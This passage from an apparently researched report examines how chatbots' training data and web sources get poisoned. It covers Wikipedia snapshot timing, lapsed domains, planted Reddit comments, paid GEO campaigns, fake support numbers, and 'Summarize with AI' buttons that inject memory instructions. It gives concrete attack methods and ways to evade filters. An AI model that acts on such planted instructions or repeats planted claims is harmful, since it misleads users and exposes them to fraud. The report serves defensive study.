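The harm also appears to have been small. The published accounts identify no patient who was harmed, and the condition was mild. Dittrich and colleagues tell boards to compare a study's risks with those people ordinarily meet online, and the web already contained far more dangerous medical falsehoods. Companies were meanwhile planting self-serving claims about health products and retirement accounts, with no jokes in the text and no intention of disclosing what they had done. Forbidding researchers to run small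 tests would not have stopped these companies.

These are good arguments for running some live tests, but weaker ones for running this test for so long. The comparison with ordinary web content both supports and weakens this defence, because bixonimania was a data void. The absence of known injuries is limited evidence, because nobody could trace the people who had seen the claim. The demonstration's effect on developers is uncertain. The journal and the preprint server dealt with the specific papers, but ChatGPT's changing answers do not show that OpenAI had fixed the underlying weakness.

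On balance, publishing a small, mild and traceable hoax in spring 2024 was defensible, but keeping it secret until 2026 was not, unless the team had a monitoring plan it has not described. Disclosing the hoax in May or June 2024 would have preserved the finding about chatbots and probably prevented the false citation.

### Which safeguards worked

The contained experiment worked best. Souly and colleagues could plant hundreds of documents in the training data of dozens of models without misleading anyone, and their results revealed more about training than either live test did.

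Among the safeguards in the live demonstrations, the choice of claim mattered most. Someone who wrongly believes in Germain's hot dog title loses nothing, and someone who believes in bixonimania will most likely spend less time at a screen or, as Gemini advised, visit an ophthalmologist. The invented name also helped, because it displaced no correct information about a real disease and let editors and journalists trace the claim to its source with a simple search.

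Permission protected the journalists on Germain's list. His quick disclosure meant that anyone who looked into the claim could soon find the truth, but it did not stop the chatbots from repeating the claim.

The clues in the bixonimania papers did not stop chatbots from repeating the claim or authors from citing the papers. They were useful later, when Nature reported the hoax, because they left no doubt that the papers were fake. Publishing only a few texts limited the exposure but did not stop the claim from spreading. It is impossible to judge whether consulting physicians and patients made a difference without knowing what they advised.

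## Which sources chatbots rely on, and how they can be protected

How far a planted claim spreads depends partly on the site that carries it, because chatbots cite some sites repeatedly. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten chatbots with web search 120 questions each in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. On average, 8.2 of a chatbot's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. Professional writers may still have written the cited pages, since many large sites carry both professional and user-written text.

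| Source | Who can add text | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Volunteer editors, mostly after publication |
| Reddit and other forums | Anyone with an account, though some communities require a record of earlier activity | Volunteer moderators and the company's software |
| Preprint servers | Researchers who register | Staff, briefly, before posting |
| News-like sites | The owner and any contributors | Editors at a real newspaper, perhaps nobody at an imitation |
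| Company support pages | The company, though others can imitate its site | The company |
| Lapsed domains | Whoever buys the name | Nobody |

Citation studies show only part of a chatbot's reliance on a site, because they leave out pages that the chatbot read but did not cite and pages used in its training. The results also depend on the questions. Questions about restaurants, for example, will lead to more citations of forum threads than questions about tax law.

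### Wikipedia

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries through several systems. GPT-4o-mini with web search, an OpenAI model that is now old, cited Wikipedia for 49% of the queries, and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) did so for 28%. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and also found that Wikipedia was the most cited site, although it received only about 3.6% of all citations. The figures are compatible because an answer that cites Wikipedia may also cite a dozen other pages.

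A false edit to Wikipedia affects a chatbot's web searches only until an editor reverts it and the search engine updates its copy. For training, however, developers usually download a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. A false edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot, even if an editor reverts it a minute later.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that they could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when Wikipedia would copy an article for a snapshot. In 18 months of edit records, about half of the edits that editors reverted lasted less than five minutes, and 90% were gone within a day. From these figures, they estimated that an adversary could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Across 35 other languages,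 the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

The real figures would be lower, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, since doing so would have harmed the volunteers who maintain the site. Before publishing, they told researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, about their findings.

Researchers proposed two defences for the Wikipedia snapshots used in training. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from an edit timed to the snapshot. It could also hold each snapshot back and apply trusted editors' later corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism removed from 50% to 90%. The delay would barely affect developers, since training takes months. Wikimedia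 acknowledged the weakness, but their paper does not report that it adopted either proposal. Developers could get much of the benefit without Wikimedia's help by comparing a snapshot with later versions of the same articles.

Neither defence works against a falsehood that editors overlook. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) gives the example of the "Zhemao" hoaxes, hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that one editor wrote for Chinese Wikipedia. They went unnoticed for more than a decade, until 2022.

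### Domains that have lapsed

People rent web domains for a limited period. If they stop paying, someone else can register the domain and publish new content at addresses that other sites and datasets still point to.

Carlini and colleagues also examined this weakness. Many collections of training images contain only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images from those addresses. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can therefore replace the images that later developers download from it, but not the captions. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. The table shows how exposed five of the collections were.

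| Collection | Released | Images on lapsed domains | Share that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Poisoning a small share of the training data was enough to do damage. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified an image the researchers had chosen in 60% of trials. In a second test, they got a safety filter to label a chosen image as explicit in more than 90% of trials.

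The researchers replaced the images only in their own copy. To count real downloads, they bought six lapsed domains for each collection. Their server returned an error message instead of an image, and a notice on each domain explained the study and offered to return the name to its former owner. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that a malicious buyer could have poisoned. They also checked two of the collections for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none.

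The defence is a content hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. The maintainer of a collection publishes each image's hash, and the developer discards any download that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six collections added hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the tool behind about three-quarters of the downloads they saw. Three collections published after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

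Hashes also reject many legitimate images, because website owners often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the images still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. More tolerant hashes would keep these images, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

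A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the dataset's maintainer collected it, so a page that was false from the start would pass. Hashes matter less for text from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves. A domain's new owner can't change an old archive file, but the next crawl may collect whatever the new owner has published.

### Reddit and other forums

Some chatbots rely on forums far more than others. Reddit received 3.3% of the citations that Liu and colleagues collected from ten chatbots. All of the Reddit citations came from four of the chatbots, and Reddit was the most cited site for two of those, Google's AI search and Grok. Huang and colleagues found that social media and forums made up 8.5% of citations in Google's AI Overviews but 0.1% in GPT-4o-mini's answers.

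Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and combine the results into a report. They asked three open systems 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the pages these systems retrieved came from sites where the public can add content, mostly Reddit. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for differently worded questions, so a single comment could affect many users' reports.

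To measure the effect, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. They changed one page for each subject and system. They put nothing on the live web because they considered doing so unethical.

| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invented product | Reports naming it when the page was returned |
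|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 38–51% comes from the last column. The middle column is a better guide to a user's risk, though it applies only if the comment survives moderation. When the systems read whole threads instead of short search excerpts, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they read, and 18% to 31% of reports still named the product.

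The subject made a large difference. Reports readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30% of reports, even when the search had returned it. In searches about weight-loss supplements, the altered page never came up, possibly because health authorities' pages dominated the results. In a later test with 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, many of them little studied, however, the agent recommended a compound that does not exist in 10% of cases.

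All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, so the rates may not apply to current commercial products, which the researchers could not test without posting on the live web. They instead counted those products' citations and found that about 12% of Gemini Deep Research's were to publicly writable sites, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's product may be less exposed, or it may have read such pages without citing them.

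#### What moderators can do

404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of Reddit's r/biohackers forum banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies were planting posts there to influence chatbots. The ban also prevents genuine users from starting discussions on these subjects.

Narrower moderation is difficult. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang points out that real people recommend restaurants too, so a moderator can't identify a planted recommendation by its wording alone. Accounts and timing may be more revealing. Reddit told AdNews, in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), that its software looks for coordinated behaviour, that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day, and that users now see 20% less spam.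 The company gave no figure for genuine posts removed by mistake.

Some planted text doesn't break a platform's rules. AdNews reports that a Reddit forum devoted to poisoning AI got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit left the forum up because it considered the posts satire. A chatbot's summary may repeat satire without showing that it is a joke, as happened with bixonimania.

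#### What developers can do

The simplest defence for a developer is to exclude sites that the public can write to. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM with a list of eight sites. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automatic grader's score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The measured loss was tiny, though the researchers concluded that blocking degrades quality. They argue that their measures were poor at detecting the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible, because someone who wants to know whether a vacuum cleaner still works after two years needs to hear from owners. Blocking also misses any public site that is not on the list.

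The planted text was hard to detect. It had lower perplexity than ordinary comments because a language model had written it in fluent prose. One common method removes text with high perplexity, on the theory that manipulated text reads strangely, and it would have deleted genuine comments and kept the planted ones. Even if low perplexity were treated as suspicious instead, the best of three detectors would rank a planted passage as more suspicious than a genuine one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

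Developers could instead ask a second language model to judge each page. Checking only pages from publicly writable sites would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted passages the second model would catch. Checking the finished report is also difficult, because the poisoned reports differed from clean reports on the same question by only a sentence or two.

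### News sites and open publishing platforms

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) counted 160,860 citations, 28.8% of them to news media. The share was smaller in the English-language studies. Huang and colleagues found that news made up 7.2% of citations for GPT-4o-mini and 2.4% for Google's AI Overviews, and *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also found that OpenAI's models cited more news than their competitors did. Allaham and Diakopoulos found few news outlets among the 25 most cited sites. They mention research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which may leave chatbots with less reliable sources.

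Well-known websites may publish articles that no editor has read. Sohu, a Chinese news portal, also carries contributors' posts, and anyone can write on Medium, where the first bixonimania texts appeared. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts on 22 sites of various kinds that chatbots often cite. On 18 of them, new posts appeared within minutes or with no visible review.

They then tested whether such posts show up in chatbots' answers. In April 2026 they published articles across nine platforms about an invented concept, an opinion on an established topic, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers that had not appeared in the chatbots' earlier answers. The researchers queried all ten chatbots daily and recorded whether each answer cited their articles and whether it repeated these details.

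Eight of the ten chatbots cited the invented concept within a week. Across all three subjects, 17.5% of that week's 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail. Once a chatbot had begun to cite the articles, the subject made a clear difference:

| Subject | Answers citing the articles | Answers repeating a detail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
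| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an established topic | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The low figures for the opinion suggest that existing pages on a subject offer some protection, although the questions also differed in other ways. Answers about the invented product cited the articles roughly eight times as often as they repeated a detail from them, so a citation alone is weak evidence that a chatbot adopted a claim.

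Liu and colleagues tested ten more invented subjects, and at least one chatbot cited or repeated the material for nine of them. They also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research method. The company published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and about an hour later the chatbot Doubao cited one and repeated its invented terms. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

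The researchers chose harmless subjects and deleted the articles from the first test after 11 days. Four days later, on the last day of monitoring, Doubao was still citing them. A publisher who removes a planted page should therefore keep checking chatbots' answers for some time, and developers should refresh their stored copies sooner.

#### Filters by source and topic

Developers can keep unwanted publishers out of training data with a list of blocked domains. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a model trained mainly on European languages. Their lists targeted domains linked to propaganda, of the kind that Latvia's media regulator restricts. They still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 topics and deleted the topics with keywords about geopolitics,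 history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The 5% is the amount of text removed, not an error rate. A topic filter cannot distinguish propaganda about the war from an independent journalist's report on it, so it almost certainly removed both. The model will have learned less about these subjects from Russian texts, including accurate ones. Bergmanis and colleagues applied the topic filter only to Russian. In other languages, the main protection against propaganda is the blocked-domain lists. This includes English, and English articles shifted answers most in Li and colleagues' retrieval test.

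A domain list removes less legitimate text because someone has judged each publisher. It goes out of date when a publisher moves to a new address, and it can't catch a planted article on a site that also publishes legitimate work.

#### Filters for AI-generated text

Many imitation news sites publish AI-generated text. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on the pages that chatbots cited in answers to questions about politics, health and the environment. It classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

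The detector correctly identified all 200 human-written texts in one test. In another, it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites known for publishing AI-generated material, so the true share of AI-generated pages may be higher than 16%. A more basic limitation of using the detector to defend against planted claims is that it would remove accurate pages written with AI and keep false ones written by hand.

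### Preprint servers

Citation studies rarely count preprints separately. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, the academic and scientific sites among the 25 most cited domains received about 3.5% of all citations, but most of those sites belonged to journal publishers. Preprints may matter more on obscure medical or technical questions, where a chatbot has few other pages to use.

Staff at preprint servers check papers only briefly before posting them, and both bixonimania papers passed this check at Preprints.org. Looking up the lead author's university, which was invented, would have taken a few minutes and cast doubt on both papers.

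Screening papers against a curated medical database could catch less obvious cases. In a laboratory test, Alber and colleagues' check of this kind caught most of the harmful content, though about one in five of its warnings was wrong. An invented disease should fail such a check because the database has no entry for it, but a newly discovered disease would fail for the same reason. False alarms would probably be more frequent on a preprint server, where researchers are supposed to report new findings. The check would be more useful for flagging papers for human review than for rejecting them automatically.

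### Company support pages

Company and brand sites received 12.9% of the citations in the study of Chinese-language AI search. A company controls its own pages, so an outsider has to break into the site, imitate it or influence chatbots through other sites.

Chatbots often use those other sites even for questions the company could answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, questions about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service produced more recurring forum and video pages than any other subject. One system found 48 such pages, and Gemini Deep Research cited a single YouTube video about cancellation 19 times. False contact details on a page like this could reach customers when they are ready to give out account information.

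Phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords or money, are a related danger. *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, describes a method that doubles the chance of such pages appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The doubled chance may still be small, so this does not show how many users are at risk.

A chatbot should take a company's phone numbers, login pages and payment details only from the company's verified domain. This rule would exclude little useful information, because few other sites are legitimate sources for these details. It should not extend to all questions about a company, because customers on a forum may explain how to cancel a service more candidly than the company does.

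### Ranking by reliability

Some of these problems would shrink if chatbots gave more weight to reliable sources. Zhang told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article from a government website "almost the same".

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) proposes a way to grade the sources cited in answers about political parties. It separates primary from secondary sources, then grades the secondary ones as low, medium or high by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. A developer could use such grades to rank search results, but they do not measure accuracy. Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, would presumably get a better grade than a forum, yet it published an article that treated bixonimania as real.

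Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site can contribute to an answer, and giving less weight to new posts on sites that are easy to publish on. They have not tested either idea. The first would worsen answers to specialised questions for which one site is the best source, and the second would delay eyewitness accounts of breaking news.

Their data also show that rankings may reflect ownership. Baidu's own sites made up 24.4% of the citations from its chatbot, Wenxin, 13.7 times their share of other chatbots' citations. Doubao favoured the sites of its owner, ByteDance, almost as strongly. Both companies are well placed to fix the problem because they control who can publish on those sites and which pages their chatbots cite.

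Search engines can also penalise manipulation. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026). Google still has to identify the planted text, which is hard when it is one fluent sentence in a genuine discussion, as the failure of Zhang and colleagues' detectors shows.

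### Warnings where sources are few

When a chatbot finds only one or two pages on a subject, ranking them does not help much, but the chatbot could tell the user how little evidence there is. For the square doughnut of Ostley Fen, an honest answer would be that the claim appears on a single local-history page and no other source confirms it.

Current systems tend to do the opposite. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini used 40% less tentative language, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it searched the web than when it answered without searching. Google's AI Overviews used 60% less than GPT-4o-mini did without search. Links to sources don't make up for this, because few users click them. In a Pew Research Center study that Huang and colleagues cite, users clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

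Liu and colleagues suggest alerting users when an answer depends on very recent pages, on a few sites, or on sites that are easy to publish on. They have not tested this idea either, so its error rate is unknown. The warning would also appear on accurate answers about small villages and rare diseases, and people who see it too often may stop reading it. To be useful, it would have to count independent sources instead of pages, because otherwise the marketing company's 13 posts on five sites would look like solid confirmation of a research method that does not exist.

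## How to recognise a commercial campaign

The 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought for $14 are a small example of a trade in which companies pay for a place in chatbots' answers. A company in fifth place on a page of search results may still get some visitors, but a chatbot often recommends one product or a short list, and a company it leaves out gets nothing from that conversation. Search advertisements are usually labelled, but *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (Beijing Youth Daily, 2026) notes that a promotion can now sit inside a chatbot's answer, where a user may take it for neutral advice.

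Companies that few people write about have the most to gain. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school explains that a company with a poor product has few genuine reviews for a chatbot to find, so it has to fake them. Wang Dingtao, an official at a Beijing industry alliance, told the Beijing Youth Daily that many buyers are small or new brands that cannot afford to advertise on large platforms. Makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are also keen, because their profit margins are high and their industries' standards are less developed.

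### Where deception begins

Chen and Zhu, two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, use four questions to distinguish optimisation from poisoning in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026): is the content true, does the company spread it by fair means, can people recognise it as advertising, and does it mislead consumers or harm competition? They add that neither frequent posting nor a chatbot's recommendation proves wrongdoing. Ge proposes four similar tests in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (2026): truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality.

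The table applies these ideas to common practices, from the most honest to the most harmful.

| Practice | Example | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate product page | A manufacturer lists dimensions and prices in a form that software can read | No |
| Openly self-serving list | A software company ranks its own product first on its own site | Not if readers can see who wrote it |
| Selective repetition | Dozens of posts repeat a product's real strengths and omit its faults | Depends on the overall impression |
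| Undisclosed review or ranking | A company pays for an "independent" comparison | Yes, about who is speaking |
| Hidden instruction | A button secretly tells a user's chatbot to favour a company | Yes, about what the button does |
| Invented facts | A seller makes up experts, test results or a whole product | Yes, about the product |
| Fraud | A false support number connects callers to a scammer | Yes, in order to take money |

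Deception therefore begins when a company hides its interest, even if every fact on the page is true. A reader who knows that the seller wrote a ranking will trust it less. Self-serving lists are harder to judge because a chatbot may repeat the ranking without mentioning who published it. It is fairest to judge the company by what a reader of the page can see, and to treat the missing attribution as a failure of the chatbot. *Our Latest Thoughts and Innovations*, the news page of the marketing agency Seer Interactive, describes such lists as one of the most common ways for brands to gain citations, although it reports a 30% monthly decline.

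To recognise selective repetition, a reviewer has to read the posts together. Chen and Zhu describe a hypothetical company that pays for posts on many platforms. None of the posts is clearly false, but together they lead a chatbot to a one-sided conclusion.

Software has made fake reviews easy to produce. The OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026), a record in a database of AI incidents, describes two companies in Hangzhou whose writing tools generated fake recommendations for a social media platform. A court ordered them to stop and to pay 100,000 yuan in damages. The case was about misleading people on the platform, but a chatbot that searches the platform could repeat the posts.

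### Chatbot placement for sale in China

On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual consumer-rights programme to expose the sale of chatbot recommendations. In the account by China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a Chinese shopping site. The insider used it to invent the Apollo-9, a wristband with "black hole-level battery life", and to publish reviews by customers and experts who did not exist. A popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several were doing so three days later. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), an AI-generated digest of a magazine report, puts the number of fake articles at just over ten.

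The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that the fake Apollo-9 wristband appeared when users asked which smart wristbands to buy. This is more worrying than if users had asked about the Apollo-9 by name, because the chatbot could have recommended many real products instead. These accounts do not report how often it recommended the fake one.

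CCTV's wristband was a demonstration, so the evidence of actual campaigns comes from the sellers. One provider told the broadcaster that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. The founder of another, Lisi Culture Media, said that "every business loves it". Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, but their prices are informative. *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (Song and Wang, 2026), an investigation by two Chinese financial journalists, lists some of them.

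| Service | Price in yuan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One low-quality promotional article | From just over 10 to several dozen | Song and Wang |
| A brand's appearance in a chatbot's answers | About 2,000 | Song and Wang |
| Three-month subscription to a GEO service | 3,600 to 32,800 (about $520 to $4,765) | China Media Project |
| Shaping what chatbots tell a listed company's investors | About 50,000 a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 a month | Caixin Global |

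The investor service could do the most financial damage. A GEO executive told Caixin that listed companies, their publicity firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings announcements. The vendor checks how chatbots answer the questions investors are likely to ask, then spreads content that supports the company's preferred account. Some clients use the same service to plant damaging claims about competitors. The executive said vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the earnings will see the company's preferred account. Clients would struggle to check this because they cannot see investors' conversations.

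Vendors' usual proof that their work succeeded is also weak. Wang told the Beijing Youth Daily that vendors ask a chatbot a question before and after the work, and count the job as done if the brand now appears. Because chatbots' answers vary, a brand may appear the second time by chance.

Estimates of the market's size are too inconsistent to show how common these services are. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites the research firm iiMedia, which valued the Chinese GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025. Analysys's *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026) puts it at 250 million yuan, about 1/140 of that figure. The two firms presumably count different things, and both figures would include honest work as well as manipulation.

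The trade continued after the broadcast. In June 2026 the Beijing Youth Daily found vendors advertising it under milder names, such as "source management". In October the market regulator in Shenzhen fined a small GEO provider 50,000 yuan for inventing rankings in bulk, according to IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The fine was about what one listed company would pay for a quarter's service. The regulator's finding is better evidence of a real campaign than the wristband CCTV invented.

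Chinese officials use the phrase "AI poisoning" for more than advertising. China Media Project found it alongside warnings about "hostile forces" and ideological attacks. A reviewer who sees the phrase in a Chinese source should therefore check which problem the writer means.

All the known evidence suggests that chatbots found the Apollo-9 through retrieval rather than training, since they recommended it within hours. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) describes companies trying to manipulate the information that chatbots retrieve. In a blog post, aritang adds that chatbots now identify the wristband as CCTV's fake, because news coverage has displaced the planted pages. Some of the fake articles could still reach a training corpus, but there is no evidence that any has.

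The digest of Caixin's report cites the 250-document study as confirmation of the danger, but that study concerned pretraining, not web search.

### Dark Sourcery and false support numbers

In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz reported that fraudsters were planting false customer-service numbers for chatbots to find (*Dark Sourcery*, on Vigilance's website). According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), someone who wants to cancel a flight asks a chatbot for the airline's number and reaches a professional-sounding call centre. The operator offers to help but charges far more than the airline would. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) adds that some operators ask for bank card details.

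The researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on social media and on government and university websites. These figures measure how much the fraudsters published, not how many customers received a false number from a chatbot or how many of those customers lost money.

Earlier investigations make the finding more credible:

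- In July 2025 the security company ZeroFox found dozens of PDFs with false contact details on a University of Michigan file-sharing site, all uploaded within 24 hours. It describes them in *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*.
- The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records people who lost money after calling numbers that Google's AI summaries had shown them.
- Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* reports false support numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Search engines' AI features listed some of them as genuine.
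- In December 2025 the security company Aurascape announced a technical report on planted airline numbers. According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, Perplexity gave its researchers a scam number for Emirates. Google's AI Overview did too, and cited ten apparent sources.

These similar methods do not mean that one group is responsible. Globes describes the people behind Dark Sourcery as several groups of hackers, so the name may cover unrelated fraudsters who copy each other.

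Google told the researchers that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. That reply concerns only the one programme and does not show whether Google's search staff acted on the finding. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because a language model's answers vary. Answers do vary, which makes a repair hard to verify, but a false number that appears in one answer out of fifty could still reach many customers if enough people ask. Some of the affected companies also declined to act, saying that nobody had broken into their systems.

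Dark Sourcery is retrieval poisoning, as far as anyone has shown. According to NEWSru.co.il, the researchers stress that the attackers poison the sources chatbots consult rather than breaking into the models. Chatbots can still find deleted posts in web archives, but the published accounts contain no evidence that any of these posts have entered training data.

### Recommendations planted in a chatbot's memory

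Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's chatbot and enters a request for a summary. In an investigation published on 10 February, Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had added a second request, to remember the company as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves this in its memory, which keeps a user's preferences between conversations, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has probably forgotten the button.

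Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to chatbots in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One was a security vendor. Free, ready-made tools had made the buttons easy to add, which helps explain why unrelated companies used such similar wording.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says that the effect varied between chatbots and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported in its own product, Copilot. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a planted recommendation. The count of 31 is probably too low, because the researchers looked mainly at links in emails. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding these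 links, but the prompts it reproduces leave little doubt about what the companies wanted.

These prompts are prompt injection, and MITRE's catalogue has a separate entry for attacks on memory. They did not change training data or search results, so a user can fix the problem by deleting the saved memory in the chatbot's settings.

### Signs that investigators can look for

Someone who finds a suspicious set of pages rarely has a contract or invoice showing who paid for them. The pages can contain clues, but each clue also has innocent explanations.

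| Sign | How it can mislead | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-identical pages | News sites reprint press releases, and shops copy manufacturers' descriptions | Whether supposedly independent authors share the same errors or posted within minutes of each other |
| Headings phrased as user questions | Genuine help pages use them too | Whether the answers lead to one product or phone number |
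| Fake reviewers or experts | Real customers use pseudonyms, and real experts may have little online presence | Whether the named employer or professional register knows the person |
| No accountable author | Many honest company pages are unsigned | Who owns the site and whether anyone answers for its content |
| New domain | Every new business has one | Whether many similar domains appeared at the same time |
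| Contact details that differ from the official ones | Companies have regional offices, resellers and outdated numbers | Whether the company confirms the number through its verified website |

Contact details are the most useful sign of fraud because the company can confirm whether a number is its own. However, a chatbot may give a wrong number that nobody planted. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* suggests that such errors are common. An investigator should therefore search for the number. If it appears beside several unrelated brands, someone has almost certainly planted it. If it appears nowhere, the model may have made it up. The fraudsters in Dark Sourcery inserted emojis and unusual characters into phone numbers to get past filters, so a search for the plain digits may miss some pages.

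Fake experts are strong evidence of deception, but they don't always reveal who is behind it. The Beijing Youth Daily describes marketers presenting nonexistent specialists as doctors at leading hospitals. A hospital can quickly confirm that it never employed such a person. A named author does not guarantee honesty, since the researchers behind bixonimania were themselves invented.

An old, respected domain can be as misleading as a new one. ZeroFox found false support numbers on the sites of several American universities and a Pennsylvania government agency. The fraudsters probably chose these sites for their reputation. An investigator who excludes .edu and .gov addresses would miss these pages. ZeroFox advises the people who run such sites to watch for sudden increases in uploaded documents and to require a login for uploads.

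Several weak signs together may still be weak evidence. An honest airline that publishes the same unsigned FAQ on its new regional sites would match four rows of the table. Invented reviewers and false contact details are stronger evidence because an honest company has no reason to use them.

The company named on a planted page may not have paid for it. A company that appears first in dozens of fake rankings may well be the customer, but a reseller who earns commission could have ordered the rankings instead. In a support-number fraud, the named company is a victim. When the pages attack a company, a competitor may be paying. Payment records, instructions to writers and a vendor's publication logs can establish who paid, which is why Chen and Zhu want companies and GEO vendors to keep records of what they publish and where.

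### Is this just ordinary marketing?

GEO companies argue that, like advertisers and search specialists, they present clients well where customers look. After the CCTV broadcast, Analysys predicted that the scandal would push the industry towards more trustworthy work instead of ending it. More than 40 Chinese organisations launched an initiative for responsible GEO in April 2026, and in June a think tank run by a financial newspaper published a guide to nine risks. *影响AI答案的红线在哪？* (Fan, 2026) describes the guide as an attempt to make accurate information easier for machines to understand. Practitioners call this "white-hat" GEO and blame the abuses on "black-hat" competitors.

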